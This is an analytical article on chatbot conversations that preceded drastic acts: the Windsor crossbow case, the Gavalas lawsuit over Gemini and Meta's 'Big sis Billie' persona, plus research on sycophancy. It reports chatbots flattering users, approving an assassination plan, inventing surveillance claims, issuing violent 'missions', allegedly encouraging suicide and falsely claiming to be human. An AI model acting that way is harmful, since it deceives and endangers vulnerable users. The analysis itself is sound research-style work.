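# Chatbot conversations that preceded drastic real-world acts: the cases and what they show

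## What counts as a chatbot prompting an act

Since 2021, several people have taken drastic action after long conversations with a chatbot. Hilliard (2023), in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, described a 19-year-old man who entered the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, meaning to kill the Queen, after three weeks of conversation with a chatbot he had come to love. O'Brien (2026), in *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*, reported on a father's lawsuit alleging that Google's chatbot Gemini sent his son, armed, to an area near Miami airport to intercept a truck that never came, days before the son killed himself. Google replies that Gemini told the man it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, described a 56-year-old former technology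 worker who killed his mother and then himself after months of exchanges with OpenAI's ChatGPT, which at several points appeared to validate his belief that she was secretly monitoring him.

In each of these cases, a person read a chatbot's text and later acted, but the cases have little else in common. What did the text contribute to the act?

A companion chatbot is one that a company sells as a friend, partner or character, such as Replika (the app in the Windsor case) or Character.AI. ChatGPT and Gemini are general chatbots. A delusion is a fixed belief that does not yield to contrary evidence, and psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, marked by delusions, hallucinations or disordered thought. Some clinicians use the term "AI-associated psychosis" (in the press, "AI psychosis") when psychotic symptoms begin or worsen alongside heavy chatbot use. The term is a description of this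 pattern, not a diagnosis, and can be used whether or not the chatbot caused or worsened the symptoms.

### How a chatbot comes to agree with its user

Nearly all the chatbots in these cases run on a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. To write a reply, the model takes in the conversation so far, assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Unless the developer has added a search tool or something similar, no step checks the reply against the facts, so a fluent and sympathetic reply can be false.

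Developers usually train such a model in at least three stages, described in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026). In pre-training, the model learns to continue arbitrary text. Instruction tuning then trains it on curated pairs of requests and answers. In preference training, people or automated judges compare two answers to the same request, and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind of answer they pick.

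Most researchers have looked to preference training for the origin of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives the standard account, which concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known form of preference training. Raters somewhat favour answers that accept the premise of the question. A second model, the reward model, is trained to predict the raters' choices and learns to give agreement higher scores. The developer then trains the chatbot to score highly with the reward model, and each round of training can strengthen the initially slight bias.

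Raters' preference for agreeable answers is weaker than the account suggests, and uneven. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared how often raters preferred the more and the less agreeable answer in three collections of human choices. The more agreeable answer led by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and much of that lead arose where the user was right and agreement was the proper answer. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points. On the same measure, annotators from five countries in another collection slightly favoured the less validating answer. The preference for validation seems to depend a good deal on who does the rating and what the developer asks them to judge.

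Automated judges can create the same pressure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write marking schemes for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, and one scheme, without anyone asking for it, rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Training a small model on schemes that stressed such values, rather than their opposites, raised its rate of wrongful agreement by about three points.

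Yang and colleagues dispute that preference training is the main source of sycophancy. They tested three small open models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. On every test, the copy from the end of instruction tuning had at least 92% of the sycophancy score of the copy after preference training, and preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. They acknowledge a weakness in this argument. Much of the instruction-tuning material came from larger commercial models that had gone through preference training, so human approval may have influenced the small models indirectly.

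In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) offer a way to resolve the dispute. They argue that researchers have been measuring two behaviours under one name. They gave 13 versions of open models multiple-choice questions and measured how much suggesting a wrong answer reduced the right answer's lead. After pre-training, the models already deferred to a claim placed in the question, but they mostly did not yet give way in conversation. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" without giving a reason, pre-trained models largely kept their answers, while every further-trained version dropped correct answers more often. If the user also named a wrong alternative, the further-trained versions switched to it on 61 to 100% of the questions they had got right.

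So user approval explains at most part of the caving, and in one of the model families that Yao and colleagues tested, preference training even reduced the caving that instruction tuning had introduced. For these cases, the caving matters more than its origin, because a frightened or elated person who keeps insisting applies the same kind of pressure. The evidence comes from small models, quiz questions and two-turn exchanges, so it shows which way the pressure pushes a model but not how strongly it would do so in a conversation lasting weeks.

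Stored memory also makes chatbots more likely to agree with users when they shouldn't. Many chatbots keep notes about a user and add them to each new question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put the same questions to 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of the invented user who was asking. The profile raised the rate of wrongful agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 and 21.4 percentage points, with an average of 6.97. Even without a profile, the models agreed wrongly 34.2% of the time when the user's message signalled no openness to disagreement, compared with 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. People with a fixed belief are, almost by definition, not open to disagreement.

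The length of a conversation also matters. Because the model continues the whole conversation, its earlier replies shape the next one, and after a hundred turns as a captive lover or a secret ally, the most likely next reply is another in the same role. Length alone does not have this effect. In the same experiments, personal conversation raised wrongful agreement, whereas a long stretch of unrelated mathematics and coding slightly lowered it. Long conversations can also weaken the safeguards that developers build in. Morrin and colleagues note that OpenAI has admitted its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations. They also describe a 40-turn OpenAI test on suicide and self-harm, in which the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer acceptable replies as the conversation went on. The October version was more consistent, so the weakness can be at least partly fixed.

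### Five things a text can contribute

In an invented case, a bookkeeper named Marta has been talking to a chatbot for a month. One evening she resigns without notice and drives eight hours to a disused observatory, certain that a message is waiting for her there. When her family reads the conversation afterwards, they might find any of the following.

The goal may have come from the chatbot. Marta was asking about star charts when the chatbot wrote, without any suggestion from her, that the observatory had received a signal addressed to her and that somebody had to collect it. Before that message, she had no plan to go anywhere.

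The text may instead have strengthened an aim Marta already had. She brought up the signal herself and asked whether she was being foolish. The chatbot replied that her instinct was sound and that few people would have the courage to follow it. Sycophancy can strengthen an aim in this way without the chatbot inventing anything.

The chatbot may have supplied information. Marta asked whether the mountain road was open in winter and how long the drive would take, and got correct answers that she could have found on a map or through a motoring club. The answers made the trip easier but didn't change her aim. How much such information contributes to an act depends on how hard it was to find elsewhere.

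Instructions go further by specifying what the person should do next. Instructions such as "Leave tonight, do not tell your sister, wait by the north gate" set a time, keep the plan from someone who might have objected, and turn a vague intention into a series of small tasks. A chatbot can give instructions for an aim even if it did not first suggest that aim.

Lastly, the text may have restrained her. The chatbot wrote that it knew of no signal and suggested that she ring her sister before deciding anything, and Marta put the journey off for a week, or turned round halfway. Accounts of cases that ended badly should include such restraint, which is easy to overlook and can come from the same chatbot that encouraged the act. The man at Windsor told police that he gave himself up after remembering a line from his chatbot saying that his purpose was to live.

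A single reply can do several of these things at once, and a month of replies usually will. The categories are for sorting passages of text, because a whole case seldom fits into just one.

### Five questions to put to each case

The contribution of the text is only one of the things worth knowing about a case. The full set of questions is this:

1. Who had the idea first? Dated messages, diaries, searches and purchases can often answer this, although a user who sets up a role-play may steer a chatbot towards an idea without ever stating it.
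2. What did the text do? It may have originated the aim, strengthened it, supplied information, given instructions or restrained the person.
3. Would the act have happened anyway? If not, the text was a but-for cause, something without which the act would not have happened. A text can also matter without being one, by changing the day, the place or the victim.
4. Was the system pursuing that outcome? Directed influence means text produced in pursuit of a particular act by the reader, as against text that merely has that effect. A model that continues a thriller in the style of a thriller can produce an order to leave tonight with no such pursuit behind it. Signs of pursuit would be a return to the act after the user had dropped it, or new arguments each time the user resisted.
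5. What did the act achieve? Marta finds a locked building, and a person who acts on a false story generally will.

Some people care about the answers for reasons beyond product safety. They accept some form of the any-channel argument, that a sufficiently capable AI could gain power through any output people read, including text. They see these cases as early evidence of what text alone can get a person to do.

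### What each kind of record can support

The answers are only as reliable as the record behind them. The strongest record is a court's finding, made after a judge has heard evidence tested by both sides. Over six days, Hilliard heard psychiatric evidence from three doctors, two of whom supported a diagnosis of psychosis and one of whom rejected it, and he gave reasons for his conclusions. Even so, such a finding answers only the question before the court, which here was the man's state of mind and culpability, not how much the chatbot contributed to the act.

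A complete log of the conversation comes next. It shows who raised what, when, and in which words, and may answer the first two questions better than a judgment. But it cannot show the user's state of mind. Morrin and colleagues, most of them psychiatrists or researchers at King's College London, point out that two users in very different mental states can write much the same sentences, and that some of the patients at highest risk say the least. A log also omits whatever else was going on in the person's life.

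A partial log is also weaker evidence because somebody chose which parts to include. The man who killed his mother posted his own exchanges online; in other cases a lawyer, a relative or the company chooses. Selection affects court records too. The Journal (2023), an Irish news site, reported the prosecutor's account of the Windsor case, in which the chatbot answered "that's very wise" when the man stated his aim. The judge did not repeat that line in his remarks.

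Complaints, the documents that open lawsuits, rank below the logs. A complaint contains the plaintiff's allegations, and a lawyer writes it to win, so its quotations may be exact and still mislead by omission. In the Miami case, the father alleges that Gemini directed a mission, and Google replies that Gemini pointed to a hotline. Both could be true of one conversation, and only the full log would show how often each happened and in what order. Press accounts rank last because a reporter may be relaying a complaint or a relative's memory, but when reporters have read the log themselves, their account should count as much as the log. The ranking reflects how much a claim has been checked, so a press account can rank last and still be true, as many are.

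Even a good record of a conversation cannot prove that it caused the act that followed. A person who is becoming psychotic may start talking to a chatbot through the night because of the illness, making heavy use an early symptom. Loneliness, bereavement or lack of sleep may lead to both the conversations and the crisis. And so many people use chatbots that some would do something terrible soon after a conversation even if it had no effect on them. Evidence that the person's beliefs changed after particular replies, or that they had no plan to act beforehand, makes a causal reading more plausible but does not rule out the other explanations.

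The cases that reach the public are also unrepresentative. A death can lead to a lawsuit and an attack leads to a prosecution, but a conversation in which the chatbot talked somebody out of a journey leaves no trace outside the company's servers. Conversations like that must therefore be badly under-reported. So, probably, are the quieter harms that Morrin and colleagues list, such as lost sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from other people. They propose that clinicians report suspected episodes as they occur, ask patients to donate transcripts, and link these to health records, so that the debate can move "from anecdotes to denominators". Until such a system exists, a collection of dramatic cases can show that these events happen, and sometimes how, but it provides little evidence of how often.

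## The Windsor Castle crossbow case in the court record

Jaswant Singh Chail, the man at Windsor, was a former supermarket worker from near Southampton. In February 2023 he pleaded guilty to carrying an offensive weapon, making threats to kill and an offence under the Treason Act 1842, which covers bringing a weapon near the Sovereign with intent to injure or alarm. Because he pleaded guilty, there was no trial and he never gave evidence. But to choose between prison and hospital, Hilliard, the sentencing judge, still had to decide how ill Chail had been and since when. He reviewed all of 2021 using purchases, searches, job applications, a journal, the chat log, police interviews and hospital notes. His remarks therefore describe the chatbot's messages alongside what else Chail was doing at the time.

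### The plan before the chatbot

Chail visited Amritsar in India with his family in 2018. He later said he was angry about the massacre of 1919, when British troops fired on a crowd in the city and killed hundreds of people. In 2023 he told a psychiatrist that he had come up with a plan to kill the Queen in early 2021, mainly as revenge but also to give his life a purpose. He also took on the identity of a Sith Lord, one of the villains of the Star Wars films, and thought of himself as destroying old empires to make way for a new one.

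Between February and April 2021 he applied to the Royal Marines, the Royal Navy, the Ministry of Defence Police and the Army, and he started an application to the Grenadier Guards. None of these applications succeeded. He later accepted that he had made some of them to get close to the Royal Family. He also tried to obtain a gun on the dark web. In September he searched online for "Sandringham Christmas". The Queen usually spent Christmas at her Sandringham estate. On 9 November he bought a crossbow and had it sent to a workplace instead of his home.

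He joined Replika on 2 December, 23 days after buying the crossbow. Police arrested him on Christmas Day, another 23 days later.

The early 2021 date is less certain than the others. Chail's journal, a long draft email, is poor evidence for it, because nobody knows when he wrote each entry and he wrote in it that he would "remove the parts of me lying". One of the psychiatrists thought he had altered passages to suggest he had always intended an act of vengeance. In the journal Chail traced the plan back to his schooldays, but he told another of his doctors that he had planned for two or three months. Hilliard relied on what Chail said in March 2023 about the job applications, and was sure it was true. Even by the shortest of these accounts, Chail was planning the act by October, before he first messaged the chatbot.

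### Three weeks of messages

Chail named his companion Sarai. BreakingNews.ie reported from a July 2023 hearing that the two exchanged 5,280 messages. They talked almost every night from 8 to 22 December, and many of the messages were sexual. Only a small fraction is public, and the prosecution picked much of that.

On 5 December he told Sarai that he was an assassin and asked whether it still thought he was a good person and still loved him. According to The Journal, the prosecutor read out replies in which Sarai said it was "impressed" and answered the question about love with "Absolutely I do". On 9 December Sarai brought up role play and suggested a romantic one.

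The exchange on 11 December later proved the most important. Chail said he was trying out something to hide his scent, and Sarai asked what would happen once he had achieved his purpose. He said he would probably die and that this was part of it. Sarai replied that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. Chail then talked about the two of them meeting after death.

Two days later he asked if he was mad, delusional or insecure, and Sarai said it did not think so. On 17 December he named the Queen as his target. Sarai called this wise and also told him "I know that you are very well trained", a line the NZ Herald reported from the prosecution's opening. Chail had written in his journal that he had no combat experience and average fitness. When he asked whether he would be able to do it, Sarai replied "Yes, you will", according to LBC's *Star Wars fanatic with AI girlfriend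 given nine-year sentence*. He asked about his chances if the Queen were at Windsor instead of Sandringham, and Sarai answered "We have to find a way". The closest thing to a command in the published messages is in the BBC's live report of the sentencing (Lee, 2023). Chail asked if he had "got to try", and Sarai told him "you have to".

On 18 December Chail suggested to the chatbot, Sarai, that it loved him only because of its programming, and asked how much had been a lie. "I'm a robot through and through," it replied. The next day it told him that their love was real. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and Sarai reassured him that this would be all right. On Christmas Eve he said that he would die the next day. Sarai answered that it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death.

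In the published messages, Sarai objected twice to Chail dying but never to his plan to kill the Queen. Sarai dropped those objections when he held to his idea of an afterlife together. This closely resembles the behaviour Yao and colleagues measured in their quiz experiments, where models abandoned a right answer under pressure from the user. The parallel is limited because those were later models and Replika was a different kind of product. Vice described it as combining its own language model with scripted dialogue, so a person may have written some of Sarai's lines in advance.

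### The surrender

Chail left his hotel in Windsor at 03:10 on Christmas morning. At 08:06, from inside the private grounds, he sent his sister and about thirty other people a video announcing that he would assassinate the Queen, with a message that his death was near. About four minutes later, a protection officer saw him walking slowly through the grounds and asked if he could help. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. The officer drew a taser and ordered him to drop the crossbow and kneel. Chail obeyed, repeating that he was there to kill the Queen.

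The police interviewed Chail two months later, when he was a patient at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital. He told them that he had been hiding in what looked like "the perfect position" when he began to think about what he was doing. He remembered that "the woman" had told him earlier in the month that his purpose was to live. He said he then realised that his purpose was not to kill anyone, so he came out and walked towards the guards, not caring whether they shot or arrested him. When an interviewer asked if he had given himself up because the plan was going to fail, he said no. Hilliard accepted that Chail remembered Sarai's words "and so he abandoned his plan".

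The chat log is good support for this, because it records the remark two weeks before the arrest, so Chail did not make it up for the police. But he had an obvious interest in saying that he had changed his mind, and some of what he said at Christmas fits that account badly. On Christmas Day, he told a nurse who examined him in custody that his purpose was to kill the Queen and that he would then be killed. The next day, at a psychiatric unit, he again described killing the Queen as his life's purpose. Hilliard seems to have taken what Chail told the officer as an admission of "earlier intentions" that he had already dropped. That reading is harder to apply to what he said to the nurse and at the psychiatric unit, although a man in his condition could well have held both ideas within a few hours.

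Dr Jonathan Hafferty, one of the psychiatrists, told the court that Chail had seen the castle as the place for "a heroic end". Hafferty was "less convinced" that Chail would have tried to kill the Queen, according to BBC News' *Windsor Castle crossbow intruder wanted 'heroic end', court told*. If Hafferty was right, an attack was less likely even without the remembered words. The defence accepted that Chail did intend to kill her, and the judge sentenced him on that basis.

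Sarai's remark was about Chail's own death, in response to his saying that he would die. The published exchange contains no plea for the Queen's life. The remark could work against the killing because Chail had planned the two deaths as one event. Once he gave up the idea that he was meant to die there, he seems to have abandoned the rest of the mission too. Nobody at Replika can have designed that effect, and Sarai was approving the attack six days later.

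### What the psychiatrists made of Sarai

Two of the three psychiatrists had treated Chail. Hafferty oversaw his care at Broadmoor from February to November 2022, and Dr Christian Brown then took over. Both concluded that Chail had been psychotic at the time of the offences and also had depression and an autism spectrum disorder. Brown thought this was a first episode of psychosis that had impaired Chail's ability to make rational choices to some extent. Hafferty went further and called his judgement and self-control "critically impaired". The third psychiatrist, Professor Nigel Blackwood, acting for the prosecution, interviewed Chail for four hours in March 2023 and found no psychosis. He saw a lonely and frustrated young man with depressive thoughts who had carried out a careful plan. BBC News (2023) quoted his view that there had been no "fundamental breach with reality".

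Blackwood and Hafferty interpreted the same facts differently. Chail had experienced a female figure and three male ones since childhood, and he came to believe that Sarai, the chatbot on his phone, was the same person as the female voice. He thought she might be an angel. Blackwood considered the figures pseudo-hallucinations, meaning that Chail knew they were unreal and could summon them when he wanted company. But Chail had described voices coming from outside his head to Hafferty. They also disagreed about the doubts Chail expressed on 18 December, when he asked whether Sarai loved him only because she was programmed to. Blackwood thought the question showed that Chail still knew he was talking to a chatbot. Hafferty thought Chail had refused to accept the reply, since he went on expecting to join Sarai after death.

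Hilliard found Hafferty more persuasive on this, and also gave weight to the effect of treatment. Sarai disappeared only after Chail started antipsychotic medication, and the prospect of losing her distressed him. Hilliard reasoned that Chail could have kept her if he had been able to call her up at will. The three men had disappeared before any medication, which counts somewhat in Blackwood's favour, but Hilliard attributed that to the calm of the hospital.

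Brown and Blackwood disagreed about whether Chail was psychotic but held similar views on the chatbot's influence. Brown thought that Chail, lonely and suicidal, would have been particularly vulnerable to the encouragement the chatbot appeared to have given him. Blackwood thought that its supportive programming may have served to "bolster and reinforce" his intentions. Neither tried to say how much difference it had made. Hilliard records no opinion on the point from Hafferty, the third expert, who treated the relationship with Sarai mainly as a symptom.

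Chail's illness also weakens their opinions. He told Brown that his angels, Sarai among them, had never told him to assassinate the Queen and had "just encouraged him". But he also saw and heard Sarai away from the phone, and continued to for weeks after his arrest, so some of the encouragement he remembered may never have appeared on a screen. The same problem affects a line in his journal saying that his love had told him his target would be at a castle. The line might mean that the chatbot had helped him settle on Windsor, where the Queen was staying that Christmas because of the pandemic. However, Hilliard quotes no message to that effect, and in the exchange the prosecution read out, Chail himself brought up Windsor. The remark about his purpose being to live is better supported because it appears in the log.

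### The judge's findings and the sentence

Hilliard was sure that Chail had not been psychotic when he applied to the forces. He was working, living at home and giving nobody cause for concern. The idea of killing the Queen "was not itself a product of mental illness". Psychosis developed gradually, from September at the earliest, and built on preoccupations that Chail already had. By Christmas Day he had lost touch with reality. He believed that his life's purpose was to avenge injustice, that he was turning into a Sith Lord called Darth Chailus, and that through the chatbot he was speaking to an angel whom he would join after death. The judge called the belief about the angel delusional. But he held that Chail still bore significant responsibility, because he had formed the plan and acted on it while well, and had kept making purchases and hiding his intentions as his condition worsened.

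The September date is relevant to Sarai's part in the illness. Hilliard could not say exactly when the psychosis began, but Brown and Hafferty both thought that Chail was already psychotic while he was searching for Sandringham and buying his equipment. If they were right, he had been ill for weeks or months before he opened the app. In that case, Sarai became a new focus for an existing illness, and it replied to him. The judge did not need to decide whether the conversations also made the illness worse, and he did not address the question.

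Hilliard imposed nine years in custody, with a further five years on licence after release. Under this hybrid order, Chail would stay at Broadmoor until he was well enough to move to prison, and his time in hospital would count towards the sentence. Brown had recommended a simple hospital order, which would have treated the case as mainly medical. Hilliard thought Chail too culpable for that and also considered public protection. The defence conceded that Chail posed a future risk. In explaining that risk, Hilliard said Chail had "harboured homicidal thoughts which he acted upon before he became psychotic".

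The maximum sentence for the treason offence was seven years. Hilliard took off four months for Chail's age, remorse and clean record, then 14 months for mental disorder, then a third for the guilty plea, which left 44 months. Chail received 16 and 48 months for the other two offences, after similar deductions and a further reduction to keep the total in proportion. Mental disorder reduced each sentence by about a sixth. Hilliard made no separate deduction for the chatbot's encouragement, which affected the calculation only through the finding of psychosis. That finding rested partly on what Chail believed about Sarai. Hilliard did not list the abandonment of the plan as a mitigating factor either.

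### The five questions applied

Chail had the idea first. His search for Sandringham and his purchase of the crossbow establish this independently of his memory. His case therefore differs from later ones in which the chatbot supplied much of the story.

Sarai's messages mostly strengthened an aim Chail already had. Sarai approved the plan, praised his abilities and told him that he was not mad. The messages may also have given him a further reason to die, since he told Brown that being united with Sarai in the afterlife was quite a big motivating factor. Chail was the first to speak of meeting after death in the published messages, but Sarai's agreement made the prospect more attractive. Sarai's "you have to" is phrased as an instruction, though it repeats Chail's own words. The permission to go early looks more practical, but Hilliard does not say what the earlier date would have been,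 and Chail acted at Christmas, which is when his September search suggests he had always meant to. Sarai's reassurance may not have changed the date.

The evidence doesn't settle whether he would have gone to Windsor without Sarai, and the judge made no finding that the chatbot caused the attack. He had the weapon and the motive before he joined Replika, and he wrote to his sister that not a lot could have stopped him, which suggests he would have gone anyway. But he also wrote that he had been lying to pretty much everyone except Sarai, and apart from the chatbot, he mentions telling only a horse in a field about the plan, the day before. Without Sarai, he might have told nobody, or he might have looked for a friend to tell. A friend who heard what he told Sarai on 5 December might have rung his family or the police.

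Hilliard's remarks link something the chatbot wrote to something Chail then did only once, in describing the surrender, with the phrase "and so he abandoned his plan." The best-tested record in the field therefore contains a judicial finding that a chatbot's words helped to stop an attack, but none that they helped to start it. The finding rests on one man's account of one morning, though that is still more evidence than anyone has that the chatbot helped to start this attack. Experiments are a better guide to whether chatbots regularly restrain people.

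Nothing in the published messages suggests that the system was trying to bring about the death of the Queen or anyone else. A program with that aim would be unlikely to tell Chail that his purpose was to live, or that it was a robot when he most needed to believe otherwise. The only new subject Sarai is recorded as raising is romantic role play. Hafferty told the court that the app offered erotic role play as a service, so this looks like the product working as sold. The company's account is missing. Associated Press' *A man was encouraged by a chatbot to kill Queen Elizabeth II* (2023) reported that emails to Replika were returned as undeliverable and that the person who answered a number listed for its offices said it was the wrong one. The company had also not replied to the BBC when BBC News' *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen* appeared. Its published terms described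 software for improving mood and emotional wellbeing and disclaimed any medical role.

Chail achieved little of what he had hoped for. He was armed and got into a part of the grounds that is never open to the public, while the Queen was in residence, but he hurt nobody and did not die. The reunion he wanted with Sarai was impossible whatever the outcome.

### How far the headline holds

The case is best known as the one in which a chatbot encouraged a man to kill the Queen, and "encouraged" is a defensible word. The prosecutor told the court that the chatbot had been "encouraging and supporting" Chail, two psychiatrists said something similar, and the messages of 17 December would count as encouragement if a person had sent them.

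The headline misleads about the order of events. "Encouraged to kill" suggests that Chail needed persuading, and could easily lead readers to think the idea came up in the chat. Some retellings go further. Firstpost's *Costly Affair* described Chail as "brainwashed" by his AI girlfriend and undecided until he had shared his thoughts with her, which is inconsistent with his buying the crossbow three weeks before she existed. In the AI Incident Database, a catalogue that researchers use, *Chatbot Encourages Man to Plot Assassination of Queen Elizabeth II* describes him as "urged" by the chatbot. The chatbot's "You have to" gives that word some support, but he had asked for it. The body of the NZ Herald's report was more accurate, noting that he had been preparing for nine months.

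The other omission is the line that he said had made him stop. Several reports from court include it, among them those by The Journal, the Associated Press and ITV News, *Man who took crossbow onto Windsor Castle grounds to 'kill Queen' jailed* (2023). The shorter agency story by Melley (2023), *UK man encouraged by an AI chatbot to kill Queen Elizabeth II*, and the BBC's explainer on the chatbot leave it out. Lee's live page mentions his change of mind but not Sarai's part in it. In the explainer, Valentina Pitardi of the University of Surrey, who had studied Replika, warned that AI friends always agree with their users and so reinforce what those users are thinking. That describes most of what Sarai wrote, but not the reply of 11 December.

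Jonathan Hall, the lawyer who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, discussed Chail in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (2025). According to DIGIT, he quoted the chatbot's approval of the plan and warned that chatbots can create a "closed loop of terrorist radicalisation". Chail's three weeks with Sarai resembled a loop in some ways, since he confided in nobody else and heard mostly agreement. But his grievance and the crossbow came from outside the conversations, and the judge found that a remark from the same chatbot led him to give up.

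## Cases in which the chatbot helped build the delusion

Chail had chosen a target and bought a crossbow before he opened Replika. In six cases from 2025, nobody has found evidence that the user had such a plan before the conversations began. The chatbot supplied part of the false story the user later acted on, and in some cases it also told him where to go or what to do. Reporters often call such an exchange a "delusional spiral", a long conversation in which user and chatbot reinforce each other's implausible claims.

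No judge has yet weighed the evidence in any of the six cases. It comes from complaints, messages that users posted or that they or their relatives gave to reporters, and the reporters' own reading of the logs. Some of these logs show who introduced an idea more clearly than anything published about Chail, but the claims about what the conversations caused have been tested far less.

### Jonathan Gavalas and the truck near Miami airport

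Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, began using Google's Gemini in August 2025 for help with writing, travel plans and shopping. He killed himself on 2 October. He had no documented history of mental health problems, according to The Decoder's *Google faces wrongful death suit*, but he was upset about his marriage and told Gemini so early on. Reporters at The Wall Street Journal read the transcripts and found that Gemini replied sympathetically and that the two soon began discussing whether an AI could be sentient. Gavalas named the chatbot Xia, and it began calling him its husband and "my king". After he switched on a voice feature for continuous conversation, they exchanged more than 1,000 messages in one day, according to NDTV's *Google's AI chatbot Gemini involved in a tragic suicide case*.

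His father, Joel Gavalas, sued Google in March 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Lawsuit alleges Google chatbot was behind a user’s delusions and death*, he alleges that Gemini's persona changed when his son activated a more capable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. From then on, he says, Gemini talked as though it and his son were deeply in love, and it convinced his son that he had to lead a war to free it from "digital captivity".

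At the end of September, according to the complaint, Gemini told Gavalas that a truck near the cargo hub of Miami International Airport would be carrying a humanoid robot from Britain. It told him to wait at a spot it called a "kill box", intercept the truck and stage a "catastrophic accident" that would destroy the vehicle, the digital records and any witnesses. He went there with knives and tactical gear, but no truck came.

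The father's lawyers argue that a massacre was prevented only because the truck never appeared. Legal Newsline quoted their claim that it was "pure luck" that dozens of people did not die. Nobody can check this inference about what Gavalas would have done if a real vehicle and driver had arrived. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) described the same allegations more cautiously, saying he "scoped out" a possible violent mission. If its quotations are accurate, the complaint does support the claim that he armed himself and travelled to a real place to meet something that existed only in the conversation.

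After the failure, Gemini allegedly told Gavalas that he was under federal investigation and that his father was a foreign intelligence asset. It allegedly proposed a "psychological strike" on Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and sent Gavalas back to the airport to retrieve his captive wife. In one exchange in the complaint, Gavalas sent a photograph of a car's number plate, and Gemini replied as if it had looked the number up, saying that the car belonged to the agents following him. A language model can write such a reply without access to vehicle records, but to Gavalas it was evidence that he was being followed.

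After the missions failed, the father alleges, Gemini told Gavalas that they could be together only if he left his body behind. Engadget's *Gemini encouraged a man to commit suicide* reported that Gemini set 2 October as the date for this. When Gavalas said he was afraid of dying, Gemini allegedly pressed him further. His father describes the period from the first mission to the death as a four-day descent.

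Google said in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had pointed him to a crisis hotline "many times". The company added that its models generally do well in such conversations but "are not perfect". A spokesperson also described the chats as part of a lengthy fantasy role-play, according to Enterprise AI World's *Google Gemini Faces First Wrongful Death Lawsuit*.

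Reporters who read the transcripts found support for both sides. Over two months, Gemini reminded Gavalas several times that it was a language model engaged in fiction, and NDTV counted at least 12 attempts to intervene. But after these reminders, Gemini went back to the scenarios. The father also alleges that his son once asked whether they were role-playing and that Gemini said no. A hotline referral can't do much for someone if the same chatbot tells him a few messages later that federal agents are outside.

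The transcripts make it harder to say who had the idea first. NDTV reported that Gavalas repeatedly steered the conversation back into the fiction, and that Gemini often followed. Even Legal Newsline's summary of the father's case says that Gemini declared itself sentient in response to Gavalas's prompts. Gavalas and Gemini therefore seem to have invented the romance and the captive AI together. The practical details seem to have come mostly from Gemini, which cast him as a spy helping it to find its way in the human world and created missions with actual addresses. Those addresses weaken the defence that this was role-play, because a user can act on a story that directs him to a real place, whatever he or the company thinks the story is for.

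Gavalas's case also comes closest of the six to directed influence, or text meant to bring about a particular act. If the complaint is accurate, Gemini told him to return to the airport after the first mission failed, and pressed him further when he said he was afraid of dying. But the act kept changing. Over four days, the missions involved a truck, the head of Google and a captive robot, and then the subject became Gavalas's own death. In thrillers, each failure leads to a larger task, so a model that was only continuing the genre would write much the same thing. The father's lawyers don't claim that Gemini wanted him dead either. They allege that Google designed it "to never break character" and to treat distress as material for a story.

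The hotline messages don't establish whether the chatbot was steering him toward his death. A system steering him that way would have been unlikely to send them, but developers often add separate safeguards that trigger on words about suicide, and messages from such a safeguard would not be evidence about the rest of the text.

In his suit in federal court in San Jose, Joel Gavalas is seeking damages and an order that would, among other things, bar Gemini from presenting itself as sentient, trapped or in need of missions to free it. Google has asked the court to dismiss the case. In a brief that MLex covered on 16 July 2026 in *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case*, the company argued that nobody can base an injury claim on a "hazard" found in words and ideas exchanged with a general-purpose AI model. It also argued that the First Amendment prevents the forced censorship of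 tools like Gemini. No ruling had come to light by early October. A ruling on the motion would not establish what happened, because at this stage the court assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim.

### An invitation to New York

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retiree in New Jersey, followed a chatbot's instruction after a far shorter conversation. He had a stroke in 2017, and Longreads noted that his mind had declined since and that Facebook had become his main social outlet. On Facebook Messenger he came across "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona run by Meta, Facebook's owner. It flirted with him, repeatedly told him it was real and invited him to its flat in New York, giving a street address and, MWN Lifestyle reported, a door code.

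His wife was alarmed when he started packing. He had not lived in the city for decades, and she told him that he no longer knew anyone there, as Horwitz reported in Reuters' *Meta’s flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*. The family tried to stop him and involved the police. On the evening of 25 March 2025 he left anyway with a suitcase, fell while hurrying to catch a train, and died of his injuries three days later. The family gave the messages to Reuters. The whole exchange was about a thousand words long.

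"Delusion" may be the wrong word for Wongbandue's false belief. He held it because a program had told him something false, and his impairment made it hard for him to see through it. Older people who lose money to romance fraud are in a similar position. Meta's interface carried a notice that AI generated the messages, but the persona contradicted the notice every time it claimed to be a woman waiting for him.

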